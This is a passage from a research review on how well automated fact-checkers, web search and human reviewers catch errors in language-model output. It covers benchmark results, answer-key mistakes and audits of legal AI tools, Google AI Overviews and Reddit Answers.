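Pavlíček and colleagues also compared several ways of searching. The simplest is a single search with the claim as the query, matching on both words and meaning. In a second strategy, the model checks after each search whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, searches for the missing fact. In another, the model writes up to three questions before it searches. The most elaborate is an agent that chooses its own searches and which passages to read. The table gives accuracy in percent.

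| Evidence and search strategy | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence at hand, single search | 81.0 | 74.2 | 65.0 |
| Full collections, single search | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 |
| Full collections, follow-up searches | 65.0 | 55.9 | 34.0 |
| Full collections, planned questions | 63.0 | 57.0 | 37.0 |
| Full collections, agent | 66.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 |

With a single search, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and no other strategy made up the loss. The agent called the model 8 to 11 times per claim, compared with about once for the single search. It was more accurate than the single search on two collections and less accurate on the third, but all three differences could be chance. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single search, the judge's input was the same for 292 of the 293 claims, yet 32 verdicts still changed, which moved accuracy by two to five points.

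Two further runs reduced the uncertainty somewhat. On 714 new claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, the agent scored 54.2% and the single search 55.7%. In a rerun on the original claims with a more stable server setup, follow-up searches gained one to four points. This is the best result from any attempt to repair the check by searching more, but it recovers only a small part of the loss.

The reasons for the loss differed between the collections. On Wikipedia, the search missed some evidence, but the checker still got 101 of the 128 claims with evidence right in both halves of the experiment. Almost all of the loss came from the 65 claims that annotators had labeled "not enough information". The checker got 49 of these right with the small collections and 14 with all of Wikipedia. The small collections often held nothing on the subject, so abstaining was easy. With all of Wikipedia, the search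 returned related passages, and the judge usually drew a definite conclusion from them.

Pavlíček and colleagues did not review those conclusions, so some may have been correct. But a judge that reaches a verdict from pages merely related to the claim may also accept an invented detail about an obscure subject.

On AVeriTeC, the checker identified 42 of 66 refuted claims with the small evidence collections but only 20 with the full ones. Many of the necessary pages were missing or hard to find. Of the 99 claims whose annotations cited web pages, only 39 had all of those pages in their full collection, and the single search returned all of them for only six. Missing pages don't fully explain the drop, because accuracy also fell by half on those 39 claims, from 26 correct to 13. The small collections also held answers that annotators had written with the verdict in mind, while the full ones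 held ordinary web text, in which the judge had to find and interpret the relevant part.

These results come from closed collections, one small model and claims written by people. FEVER claims are usually short and concern one fact, unlike a qualified sentence in a research report. The team had used all 293 claims while developing the checker, which could have affected the comparison in either direction, though the 714 other claims were new. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study by Joren and colleagues in which small models abstained or erred despite having sufficient evidence, while large ones tended to answer even without it. A checker with a stronger model could therefore abstain needlessly less often but give more unjustified verdicts.

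Nobody has tested separately how much choosing better passages would help when the right page is in the collection. DeepFact-Eval, which returns to each document with follow-up questions, did much better than older checkers, but the comparison covered its whole procedure, so the gains can't be attributed to one step.

### What search results do to a verdict

*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) shows how receiving search results affects a judge. The researchers had GPT-4o write 47 news stories from prompts with false premises. Some described impossible events, such as the late basketball player Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers. Others got a detail wrong, such as dating the women's final of the 2024 Australian Open to January 20 instead of January 27. The researchers split the stories into 697 claims by hand, so that no error could be lost at that step, and looked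 up whether each claim was true.

GPT-4o then judged every claim twice, once from memory and once with up to five results from a Google search for the claim. The table is calculated from the paper's counts.

| | From memory | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| False claims: caught | 39% | 72% |
| False claims: accepted as true | 5% | 13% |
| False claims: no verdict | 56% | 16% |
| True claims: accepted | 87% | 68% |
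| True claims: judged false | 2% | 15% |
| True claims: no verdict | 11% | 18% |

Search reduced the share of claims without a verdict from 45% to 16%, but raised the share of wrong verdicts from 4.7% to 13%. The net effect was still positive, because the gap between the catch rate and the false alarm rate grew from about 36 to 57 points. Nearly all of the benefit came from false claims. On true claims, GPT-4o did worse with search results than without them.

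GPT-4o gave more verdicts after a web search, but they were less reliable. When it gave a verdict from memory, it was wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 16% after a search.

Yao and colleagues examined the 92 wrong verdicts that GPT-4o gave with search. Irrelevant results accounted for 55, faulty reasoning for 27 and empty searches for 10. When a search returned nothing, GPT-4o often still gave a verdict, perhaps because it took the empty list as a sign that the claim was false. It was right in 64 of those 74 cases. Answering "false" after an empty search would do well on these claims, since 76% of them were false and many described events that had never happened. In a text with few errors, the same habit would mostly produce false alarms on true but obscure claims.

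As a remedy, Yao and colleagues recommend more precise retrieval and human review of claims without evidence. They tested neither.

A test with better evidence seems to show much larger gains. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on claims rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization. It tested the models with reasoning or search on more than 6,000 claims. The models chose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answered that they lacked information. Scores are F1 averaged over the six ratings.

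Without search, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning added 0.06 on average where it helped. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but two Gemini 2.0 models scored lower with it. These two almost never cited a page, which suggests they made little use of the search tool. DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from search as moderate overall.

Even the large gains for GPT-4o are weak evidence that search would catch errors a model has just made. In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article that rated the claim, and no such article exists for a new error in a research summary.

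The proposed repair has the same problem. DeVerna and colleagues built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the ones most similar to the claim. This raised F1 by an average of 233% across models over the original scores, and GPT-4o with nine summaries reached 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top six for 98% of the claims, so a model only had to recognize the matching summary and copy its rating.

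The experiment by DeVerna and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that models are limited mainly by access to the right information and not by how they reason over it, because whenever it gave the models evidence, it included the verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues came closer to testing a model on evidence alone, and their small judge gave or ended up with a wrong verdict on about a quarter of the claims for which it had the complete evidence. Curated evidence probably helps, but nobody knows how much of the 233% improvement would remain if the summaries left out the ratings.

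Search results can also disagree. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 254 questions for which a search returns a mix of right and misleading answers, or no right answer. The model has to find a fact rather than check a claim, but the difficulty is similar. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8 | 11.8 |
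| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 63.8 |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, lost half of its correct answers when it received search results. Its accuracy fell even on questions whose answers never change, from 32.9% to 15.2%. GPT-5, released later that year, gained 26 percentage points with search results.

The comparison favors GPT-5 in two ways. It used ChatGPT's built-in search, while Pham and colleagues pasted Google results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt. They also tested GPT-5 after publishing the questions, so it could have seen them in training or online. Still, the results suggest that a stronger model with its own search tool can handle many misleading pages that a weaker model cannot.

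Letting models reason for longer is a less reliable fix. Pham and colleagues found that GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier reasoning models often stopped improving, or got worse, with more reasoning. Even at its best setting, GPT-5 answered only 43.2% of the 111 hardest questions correctly.

With search, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3 did worse when none of the results contained the answer than when the results conflicted. GPT-4.1 answered 18.2% of the questions correctly when the answer was missing and 22.2% when the results conflicted, while o3 scored 30.0% and 34.7%. The gaps are small but make sense, because conflicting results at least include the right answer.

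### When the sources are wrong

A judge can read its evidence perfectly and still pass an error if the page contains the same error. Experiments that use Wikipedia as the standard of truth, such as FActScore and FEVER, cannot detect this because they count a claim that agrees with a mistaken article as true.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) introduces CLAIRE, a system that searches for contradictions between statements in Wikipedia, and WikiCollide, a set of real inconsistencies from the English edition. When two statements contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a checker's verdict can depend on which article its search returns.

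Contradictions reveal only some of the errors, however, because CLAIRE cannot find a mistake that every article repeats. A count of inconsistencies is therefore a poor estimate of how much of Wikipedia is wrong, and it does not measure how often a language model's error matches one in an article.

Repetition makes errors look better supported than they are. Suppose each of two pages has a 5% chance of giving the wrong date. If their writers worked independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. If one writer copied the date from the other page, the chance that both are wrong is still 5%, and the second page adds no evidence. A checker that counts agreeing pages can't tell these situations apart unless it finds out where each writer got the date.

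DeepFact-Eval accepted a false sentence because it relied on one paper's inaccurate description of an earlier work. Machine-written pages could make such mistakes more common. Yao and colleagues mention websites that publish automatically generated news for advertising revenue. If one of these sites publishes a model's false claim, a later search for that claim can return the page as support.

About 11 of SealQA's 254 questions contain a false assumption, and some of these concern common misconceptions. With search, GPT-4.1 answered one of the 11 correctly, DeepSeek-R1 two and o3 three. Without search, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 answered none correctly, so search may have helped slightly, but 11 questions are too few to compare the models.

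A checker might catch more errors if it traced each claim to the original study, document or dataset instead of relying on a description of that source. It could also search for pages that contradict a claim before accepting it, much as CLAIRE does within Wikipedia. None of the experiments described here measured how many more errors either change would catch.

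## How well people detect the errors when they can search

People still have to decide what to do with each claim an automatic checker flags, and they write the answer keys that researchers use to score checkers. If people often miss subtle errors even when they can search, human review is a weak safeguard, and published catch rates are less certain than they look.

### Lay readers with search results

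Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, asked 560 adults in the United States to rate short answers by language models from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Each participant rated three correct answers, three with a minor hallucination and three with a major one. One group of 191 saw only the question and the answer. Another 192 also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for the question, and the remaining 177 ran a search themselves.

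The researchers planted the errors by having GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write a correct answer of two or three sentences and then falsify it. For a minor hallucination, they told the models to falsify the answer by "changing some minor but important information or adding a twist" while keeping it believable. For a major one, they asked for "substantial and noticeable changes or twists". The two levels therefore reflect the instructions, and the size of the actual changes may vary. The researchers confirmed by hand that the falsified answers were wrong.

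| Search condition | Correct answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, participants rated answers with minor errors only 0.32 points lower than correct ones. This gap roughly doubled with search, to 0.62 points when participants were given search results and 0.74 when they searched for themselves. But the average rating for answers with minor errors stayed above 3, the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned toward believing these answers even with search.

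The average ratings don't show how many people caught the errors. An average of 3.4 could mean that most people were slightly inclined to believe the answer, or that 60% believed it completely and 40% rejected it completely.

In about 91% of cases, at least one search result contained the correct answer to the question. However, a minor error may concern some other detail, which the results may not mention. Participants who searched for themselves started with a query the researchers had entered. They could edit it, but they left 97% of the queries unchanged, so few searched for the detail that was wrong. They also had little reason to work hard, since they earned $3 for a task that typically took 13 minutes.

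People who said they enjoy difficult thinking rated major hallucinations lower than other participants did, but not minor ones. Yet they were more confident in all their ratings. Nahar and colleagues suggest that motivation alone may not be enough to detect subtle errors.

Running the search themselves made participants trust correct answers more. Supplied results did not have this effect, even though the two sets of results were about equally relevant and accurate. The increased trust is a benefit because readers who doubt true statements also lose information.

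These questions were probably easier to search for than a detail in a research report, because many web pages discuss their topics. They came from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark on which models' false answers often repeat popular misconceptions. Typical questions are whether spicy food can cause ulcers and what happens if you swallow gum.

### Reading passages or reading an explanation

A person checking a claim can read search results or ask a model to read them and explain whether the claim is true. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches with 80 crowdworkers. Each judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, and each claim took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to verify.

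The crowdworkers were in five groups of 16. The first saw only the claims, and the second also saw ten paragraphs from a Wikipedia search. The third instead read an explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from those paragraphs. The fourth got both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth read two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

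Overall, the paragraphs and the single explanation helped about equally. People's accuracy was 59% without evidence, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs. But ChatGPT's verdict was right for only 78% of the claims, and the results differed greatly between the claims it got right and those it got wrong.

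| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no evidence. Showing them the paragraphs as well raised accuracy only from 35% to 43%, which could be chance with groups this small. Participants often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs. Those who overruled a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself, which a better-written explanation would not do.

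One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers in career wins, when he ranks fifth. When asked to argue for the claim, ChatGPT attributed it to Wikipedia, and some participants believed it even though the opposing explanation gave the correct rank. The error is a single word, and the supposed source made it more credible.

The paragraphs were less misleading, but they did not help much with the hardest claims. On claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people with the paragraphs were right 54% of the time, compared with 49% for people without evidence. Each group made only about 70 judgments on such claims, so the difference is uncertain. The search was part of the problem, since the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary sentences for only 81.5% of the claims.

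GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a newer one would be wrong less often. If the model were right 95% of the time and the rates in the table stayed the same, people would be right about 84% of the time with an explanation and 78% with paragraphs. Explanations would then give higher overall accuracy, but someone who accepted every verdict would be right 95% of the time, so human review would make the result worse. People reading explanations would also miss about two-thirds of the model's mistakes. Someone who wants to find the errors a checker has missed should therefore not rely mainly on the checker's own explanation.

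### Half an hour on a specialist question

Many subtle errors concern subjects that the reader doesn't know well. The best-known evidence on how much web access helps then comes from GPQA (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions to be "Google-proof", so a search should not reveal the answer.

Highly skilled people from outside each field then tried to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), they spent more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access and got 34% right. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65% right, or 74% excluding the questions they later identified as flawed.

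Answering a GPQA question is different from checking a claim. Someone checking a claim knows what to look up, and often one passage settles it. A GPQA question typically requires several steps of reasoning, and its writers tried to make sure that no single page would give the answer. However, the validators had an advantage over someone checking a text, because they knew that exactly one of the four options was correct.

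A rough conversion is still possible if we treat each question as four claims, one true and three false. Someone who picks the right option 34% of the time accepts a false one the other 66% of the time, and so rejects 78% of the false claims but also 66% of the true ones. The difference is 12 percentage points, compared with 53 for the experts and zero for someone who guesses.

GPQA therefore provides evidence mainly about claims whose truth has to be worked out, such as a proposed mechanism in chemistry. For these, half an hour of searching is a poor substitute for expertise. GPQA provides little evidence about wrong dates or misquoted papers, which a careful non-expert with the right document can often detect.

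Models have since become better at such questions than the people who might check them. On GPQA Diamond, which contains 198 of the hardest questions, GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. A non-expert who reviews such a model's answers will find few errors, because the model makes few and the reviewer probably can't detect those that remain.

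### Experts in their own fields

Expertise should help people detect errors, and Huang and colleagues tested how much. PhD students labeled the sentences in DeepFact-Bench, working on topics they had published on and choosing the reports they felt most confident about checking. A quarter of their sentences were hidden test claims with known answers, and the students knew that their full pay depended on passing a hidden test.

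Without help from a checker, the experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, despite high confidence in their verdicts. They later reviewed the hidden claims and agreed with 99.3% of the answers, so faulty test claims can't explain the low score.

This figure is easy to misread because most of the hidden claims were false. Huang and colleagues aimed for four unsupported claims to every supported one, and the final test set had 120 planted errors and 23 true claims. Someone who flagged every claim would have scored 84%. The experts judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly, so they caught between 64 of the 120 errors (53%), if they recognized all 23 true claims, and 87 (73%), if they wrongly flagged every true claim. Their catch rate was probably toward the lower end of that range, since they are unlikely to have rejected most of the true claims.

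The experts' accuracy on an ordinary text would be much higher than 60.8%. Suppose they caught 55% of false claims and accepted 90% of true ones, which is consistent with that figure. In a text with 5% false claims, they would judge 88% of the claims correctly but still miss 45% of the false ones.

Verifying one claim can take hours, and a report can contain hundreds of claims. In a pilot round, Huang and colleagues saw checkers' attention fade as the work went on. Checkers were also slower and less reliable on topics even slightly outside their specialty. For example, a researcher who trains language models with reinforcement learning had trouble verifying a report on how models use retrieved documents.

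### Reviewing a checker's reasons

The same experts did much better when they reviewed a checker's work. In each of three further rounds, they saw a checker's verdicts and reasons and could revise their own labels. They did not know how good the checker was, and Huang and colleagues warned them that it made mistakes. The checkers became stronger each round, and the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. By the end, the experts were right about 130 of the 143 claims, so they had caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors, or 89%.

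The table shows what happened to the hidden claims. The shares of correct claims add up to 60.8% before the review and 80.4% after it, so the table covers the first of the three rounds.

| Expert's first verdict | Checker's verdict | Expert's final verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
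| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The experts did not simply copy the checker. They scored 80.4%, while the checker was right about 73% of the claims. When the checker contradicted their verdicts, the experts kept 19 of the 23 that were correct and changed 32 of the 40 that were wrong.

Si and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, usually followed wrong explanations. The experts knew more about the subject, but they had also reached and justified their own verdict before they saw the checker's. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account of the project by Amazon, where several of the researchers work, attributes the experts' improvement to the change in their task. An expert working from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and decide, while a reviewer can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases.

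Huang and colleagues similarly found that one model's verdicts became more accurate after another model reviewed them. This suggests that comparing two independent attempts helps, whoever does the comparing.

How much of the experts' gain came from the checkers is less certain, because the experts returned to the same claims up to three times and no comparison group took a second look without a checker. But the pattern in the table suggests that the checker mattered. For the 16 claims that both the expert and the checker got wrong, the checker's verdict gave the experts no reason to look again, and none of them found the error in the first review.

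The reviews were also fairly quick. All three rounds together took 34.5% of the experts' total time, about half as long as the first labeling. The study supports checking a report by judging the important claims first, then consulting the checker and spending most of the extra time on disagreements.

### Mistakes in the answer keys

If specialists miss this many errors, their labels must contain errors too. Even after three reviews, about 9% of the experts' verdicts on the hidden claims were wrong. If they were wrong equally often on the other 478 claims in DeepFact-Bench's test set, about 43 labels would be wrong, and a perfect checker would score only about 93%.

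Agreement between annotators is weak evidence that their labels are correct. HalluHard's two annotators agreed on 92.5% of their content verdicts, but two people can overlook the same detail. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues noticed that a second annotator from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which raises agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 test sets, including RAGTruth. Each example pairs a statement with a document, and the label records whether the document supports the statement. Four language models judged every example. If a model disagreed with the label and its reasoning passed three checks, for completeness, coherence and soundness, two of the researchers examined the example.

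Seo and colleagues examined 344 examples this way. The label was wrong in 117 and debatable in 159, and the models were wrong in 68. Wrong or debatable labels therefore made up about 16% of the whole collection. They caution against applying this rate to the original test sets, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the examples.

Many debatable cases depended on how much a judge may infer. In one, a news article referred to the "Red Devils", a nickname of Manchester United, and the statement referred to "United". A judge who knows the nickname accepts the statement, while one who relies only on the text may reject it. Other cases depended on whether it is acceptable to round 1,000.3 to 1,000. The annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples they reviewed.

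Correcting the labels changed the models' scores considerably. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 on a combined score for supported and unsupported statements. The score of MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, rose by less, so it fell from second to fifth place among nine models.

Most of the wrong labels seem to have been "unsupported" labels on statements that the document did support. During the cleanup, the number of unsupported examples fell by about 180, while the number of supported examples grew slightly even though the researchers removed the debatable ones. A checker that correctly passed one of the mislabeled statements would have appeared to miss an error.

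This kind of mistake can badly distort a catch rate when most claims are true. Suppose a test has 250 false and 750 true claims, roughly the mix in Factcheck-Bench, and a checker flags 90% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. Suppose also that the answer key mislabels 4% of each kind, independently of the checker's mistakes. The key then lists 270 claims as false, of which 240 are false and 30 are true. The checker flags 216 of the 240 and 3 of the 30, so its measured catch rate is 219 out of 270, or 81%, instead of 90%. Some published catch rates may be too low for this reason.

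### Auditing only the disagreements

Huang and colleagues found many doubtful labels when they ran DeepFact-Eval on older test sets. For example, SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts, labeled as "supported" the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reported no convincing association for common variants of the gene, but mentioned a rare mutation that was somewhat more frequent among patients. DeepFact-Eval rated the claim false, and the expert who reviewed the case agreed. The person who labeled the claim had apparently not noticed that it left out the restriction to common variants, and readers of a model's answer might miss such an omission too.

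After reviewing such disagreements, Huang and colleagues raised their estimates of DeepFact-Eval's accuracy by about ten points on SciFact, to 94.7%, and by eleven points on Factcheck-Bench, from 82.0% to 93.0%. The revised estimates are probably too high.

On SciFact, the checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels, which gives it an accuracy of 84.6%. Huang and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and raised this to about 95%. In 12 cases the abstract did not establish the label, and they counted all 12 in the checker's favor, although a label without good evidence can still be correct. Experts who did not know which reasoning was the checker's could settle ten of the other 17 cases, and preferred the checker's reasoning in four. Huang and colleagues applied that 40% to all 17. Counting only those four cases in the checker's favor gives an accuracy of 86.7%, so most of the increase comes from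 how they counted the other cases.

The Factcheck-Bench estimate is also rough. The checker disagreed with 36 of 200 labels, and Huang and colleagues attribute 32 of the disagreements to doubtful labels. Counting the checker as right in all 32 would give an accuracy of 98%, while the reported 93.0% corresponds to counting it as right in 22. Some of the disputed claims have no clear answer, such as the claim that China's Olympic success since the 1980s has been remarkable. Leaving these out would be fairer than counting them as successes.

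A more basic problem is that Huang and colleagues reviewed only the cases where the checker and the label disagreed. This kind of review can raise the checker's measured accuracy but never lower it. If the checker and the original annotator both accepted the same false claim, the checker's verdict still counts as correct.

In the first review round of the expert study, the expert and the checker agreed on 80 hidden claims and were both wrong about 16 of them (20%). The rate is probably lower on other test sets, because most of the hidden claims were errors designed to be hard to notice. Even if only 5% of the 164 Factcheck-Bench labels that the checker agreed with were shared mistakes, its accuracy would be about 89% instead of 93%. At 20%, its accuracy would be about 77%, which is lower than before the review.

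Seo and colleagues' cleanup has the same weakness, since a human reviewed an example only if at least one of four models disagreed with its label. They left those four models out of their ranking, which removes the most direct advantage. Models that reason like those four could still benefit, which may explain part of MiniCheck's fall.

Reviewing a random sample of the agreements would show how large the bias is. For Factcheck-Bench, a blind review of 50 of the 164 agreements would show whether the rate of shared mistakes is closer to 1% or 20%, and would take little more work than reviewing the 36 disagreements.

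## Audits of products in everyday use

Many commercial products now search the web before they answer. There is no answer key for their answers, so auditors have to check them by hand or with an automated checker. The error rate an audit reports therefore depends on how well the auditor checked.

### Legal research tools

Law firms can buy tools that search a database of court decisions and statutes, then use a language model to write an answer with citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They registered their 202 questions before the test, so that they could not later pick the ones the tools got wrong, and reviewed the answers by hand.

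An audit of legal research tools counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. By this rule, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers and Westlaw's tool in 33%. GPT-4 without a legal database did so in 43%, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) in LLRX, an online journal on law and technology.

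These rates make a tool that often gives no usable answer look more reliable than it is. Magesh and colleagues call an answer incomplete if the tool declined to answer, did not address the question or gave no sources, and more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete. It hallucinated in at least 17% of all cases, which is more than 40% of its complete answers. The same calculation gives 44% for Westlaw's tool and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

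The rates are for whole answers, and a single false statement is enough to fail an answer, so they can't be compared directly with HalluHard's rates, which are mostly shares of claims. If each answer contained ten claims and errors were independent, an error rate of about 2% per claim would produce Lexis+ AI's 17%, and about 4% would produce Westlaw's 33%.

In one of the errors, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in an answer about abortion law and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. The standard no longer applied, because the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. *Reynolds* is a real decision that no court has overturned, and it does describe *Casey*, so a checker who looked it up and read it would still need to search for later decisions to find the error.

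Another error was easier to find. Lexis+ AI was asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it offered *Luther v. Locke*. The case is real, but other courts had hardly cited it, and Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, as anyone who opened the decision could have seen.

LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which is accurate only in that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also meet that standard. They consider misused real cases potentially more dangerous than invented ones, because the misuse is harder to spot.

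The tested tools date from May 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the results to current versions, but also reports that in April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One brief isn't enough to estimate how often the newer tools fail.

Some evidence suggests that the questions are still hard. Fan and colleagues took most of HalluHard's legal questions from Magesh and colleagues' set, and their judge rejected 33% of the claims Claude Opus 4.5 made on the legal questions when it used web search. That model is much newer than the 2024 tools, but it searched the open web instead of a legal database and had to meet a stricter citation rule.

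### Google's AI Overviews

Far more people see AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above its search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, compare each claim with the full text of the pages the overview cited.

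| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Not addressed in the text of the cited pages | 7.0% |

The claims in the last three rows, 11.0% of the total, lacked proper support. An overview contained about 13 claims on average, so there was roughly one contradicted claim for every three overviews.

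Some of the contradicted claims are subtle. One overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. According to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit, a difference most readers would not notice.

But not all of the 11.0% is false. When an overview dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, one cited page gave 2023 and another 2024, so the claim counted as unsupported even if 2024 was right. Xu and colleagues also couldn't read social media and video pages, and YouTube, Facebook and Instagram together made up almost 13% of all citations. Some of the claims in the table's last row may have come from those pages.

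The checker could also have missed errors. In a sample of 100 overviews, it left out 273 facts, about one in six, when it split the text into claims. Nobody checked those facts, and 62 of the overviews contained at least one of them.

Two annotators tested the verdicts by reviewing 20 claims from each row of the table. They agreed with all 60 verdicts of "unsupported" and with 38 of the 40 verdicts of "supported". In the other two cases, the checker had overrated the support. One of these was among the 20 claims rated clearly supported. If that claim had no support and the sample is typical, the true share of unsupported claims would be about 15%, and the checker would have caught only about 71% of them. If the claim had vague support, the share would stay close to 11%.

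The review is better evidence that the checker's flags were right than that it found most of the errors. The evidence about the flags is also limited, because the annotators read the references that the checker had matched to each claim. If the supporting passage was on another cited page, they could have made the same mistake as the checker.

The sites cited in Google's overviews averaged 0.732 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary results on the same page. But Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources was largely unrelated to whether the overviews' claims matched them. A reader who checks only which sites an overview cites therefore learns little about whether it describes them correctly.

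The 11.0% also applies only to trending searches. More than a third of the overviews were about sports, where news sites report the same facts many times. Details from research papers are probably harder to summarize correctly, judging by HalluHard's higher rates.

### Two checkers, two error rates

Reddit Answers is a search feature that summarizes Reddit users' comments. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) tested whether the comments support the summaries. They checked 2,000 claims against the comments quoted in the answer, other comments listed as its sources, and the eight most similar comments elsewhere in the same discussions. A claim counted as unsupported only if none of these comments supported it.

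Two models checked the claims. MiniCheck, which was built to compare claims with documents, flagged 28.8%, and GPT-4o-mini flagged 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%.

The true rate could lie outside the range of 8.7% to 31.1%, because both checkers can make the same mistake. They can both reject a supported claim, for example because its support is spread over several comments, or both accept an unsupported one. Goyal and colleagues conclude that they cannot identify the true rate from their measurements.

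Some arithmetic shows why. With e as the share of claims that are really unsupported, and r and f again as the catch rate and false alarm rate, the total share that a checker flags, F, is

F = e·r + (1 − e)·f

which can be rearranged to

e = (F − f) / (r − f)

An auditor observes F but needs r and f to calculate e. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy, the average of r and 1 − f, was 77.4% on a standard collection of tests. This means r − f was about 55 percentage points, but it doesn't determine either rate. If the difference is the same on Reddit comments, all of the following are consistent with flagging 28.8% of the claims.

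| False alarm rate (f) | Catch rate (r) | Claims really unsupported (e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 34% |
| 15% | 70% | 25% |
| 20% | 75% | 16% |
| 25% | 80% | 7% |

A 15-point change in the false alarm rate changes the estimate nearly fivefold. The second checker doesn't solve the problem, because it adds two more unknown rates. The auditor would need people to label a sample of these same claims, including some that both checkers had passed.

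The disagreement was worst where the evidence was hardest to match. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 on comments quoted in the answer and 0.09 on comments the answer had not shown. Goyal and colleagues note that factuality checkers often disagree when a text paraphrases heavily or combines several passages, and Reddit Answers does both.

Comparisons within the audit are more reliable than the rates themselves. Answers about finance had the highest share of unsupported claims under both checkers, at 37.5% and 13.5%. A biased checker can still rank topics correctly if its mistakes are about equally common in each.

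A related change in the summaries may be hard for either checker to detect. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the answers based on them. If a commenter writes that a treatment worked for her and the summary simply recommends it, the summary has dropped the qualifier "for me". A checker may accept the claim because the comment mentions the same treatment and result. Goyal and colleagues measured the change in wording but not how often it made a claim wrong.

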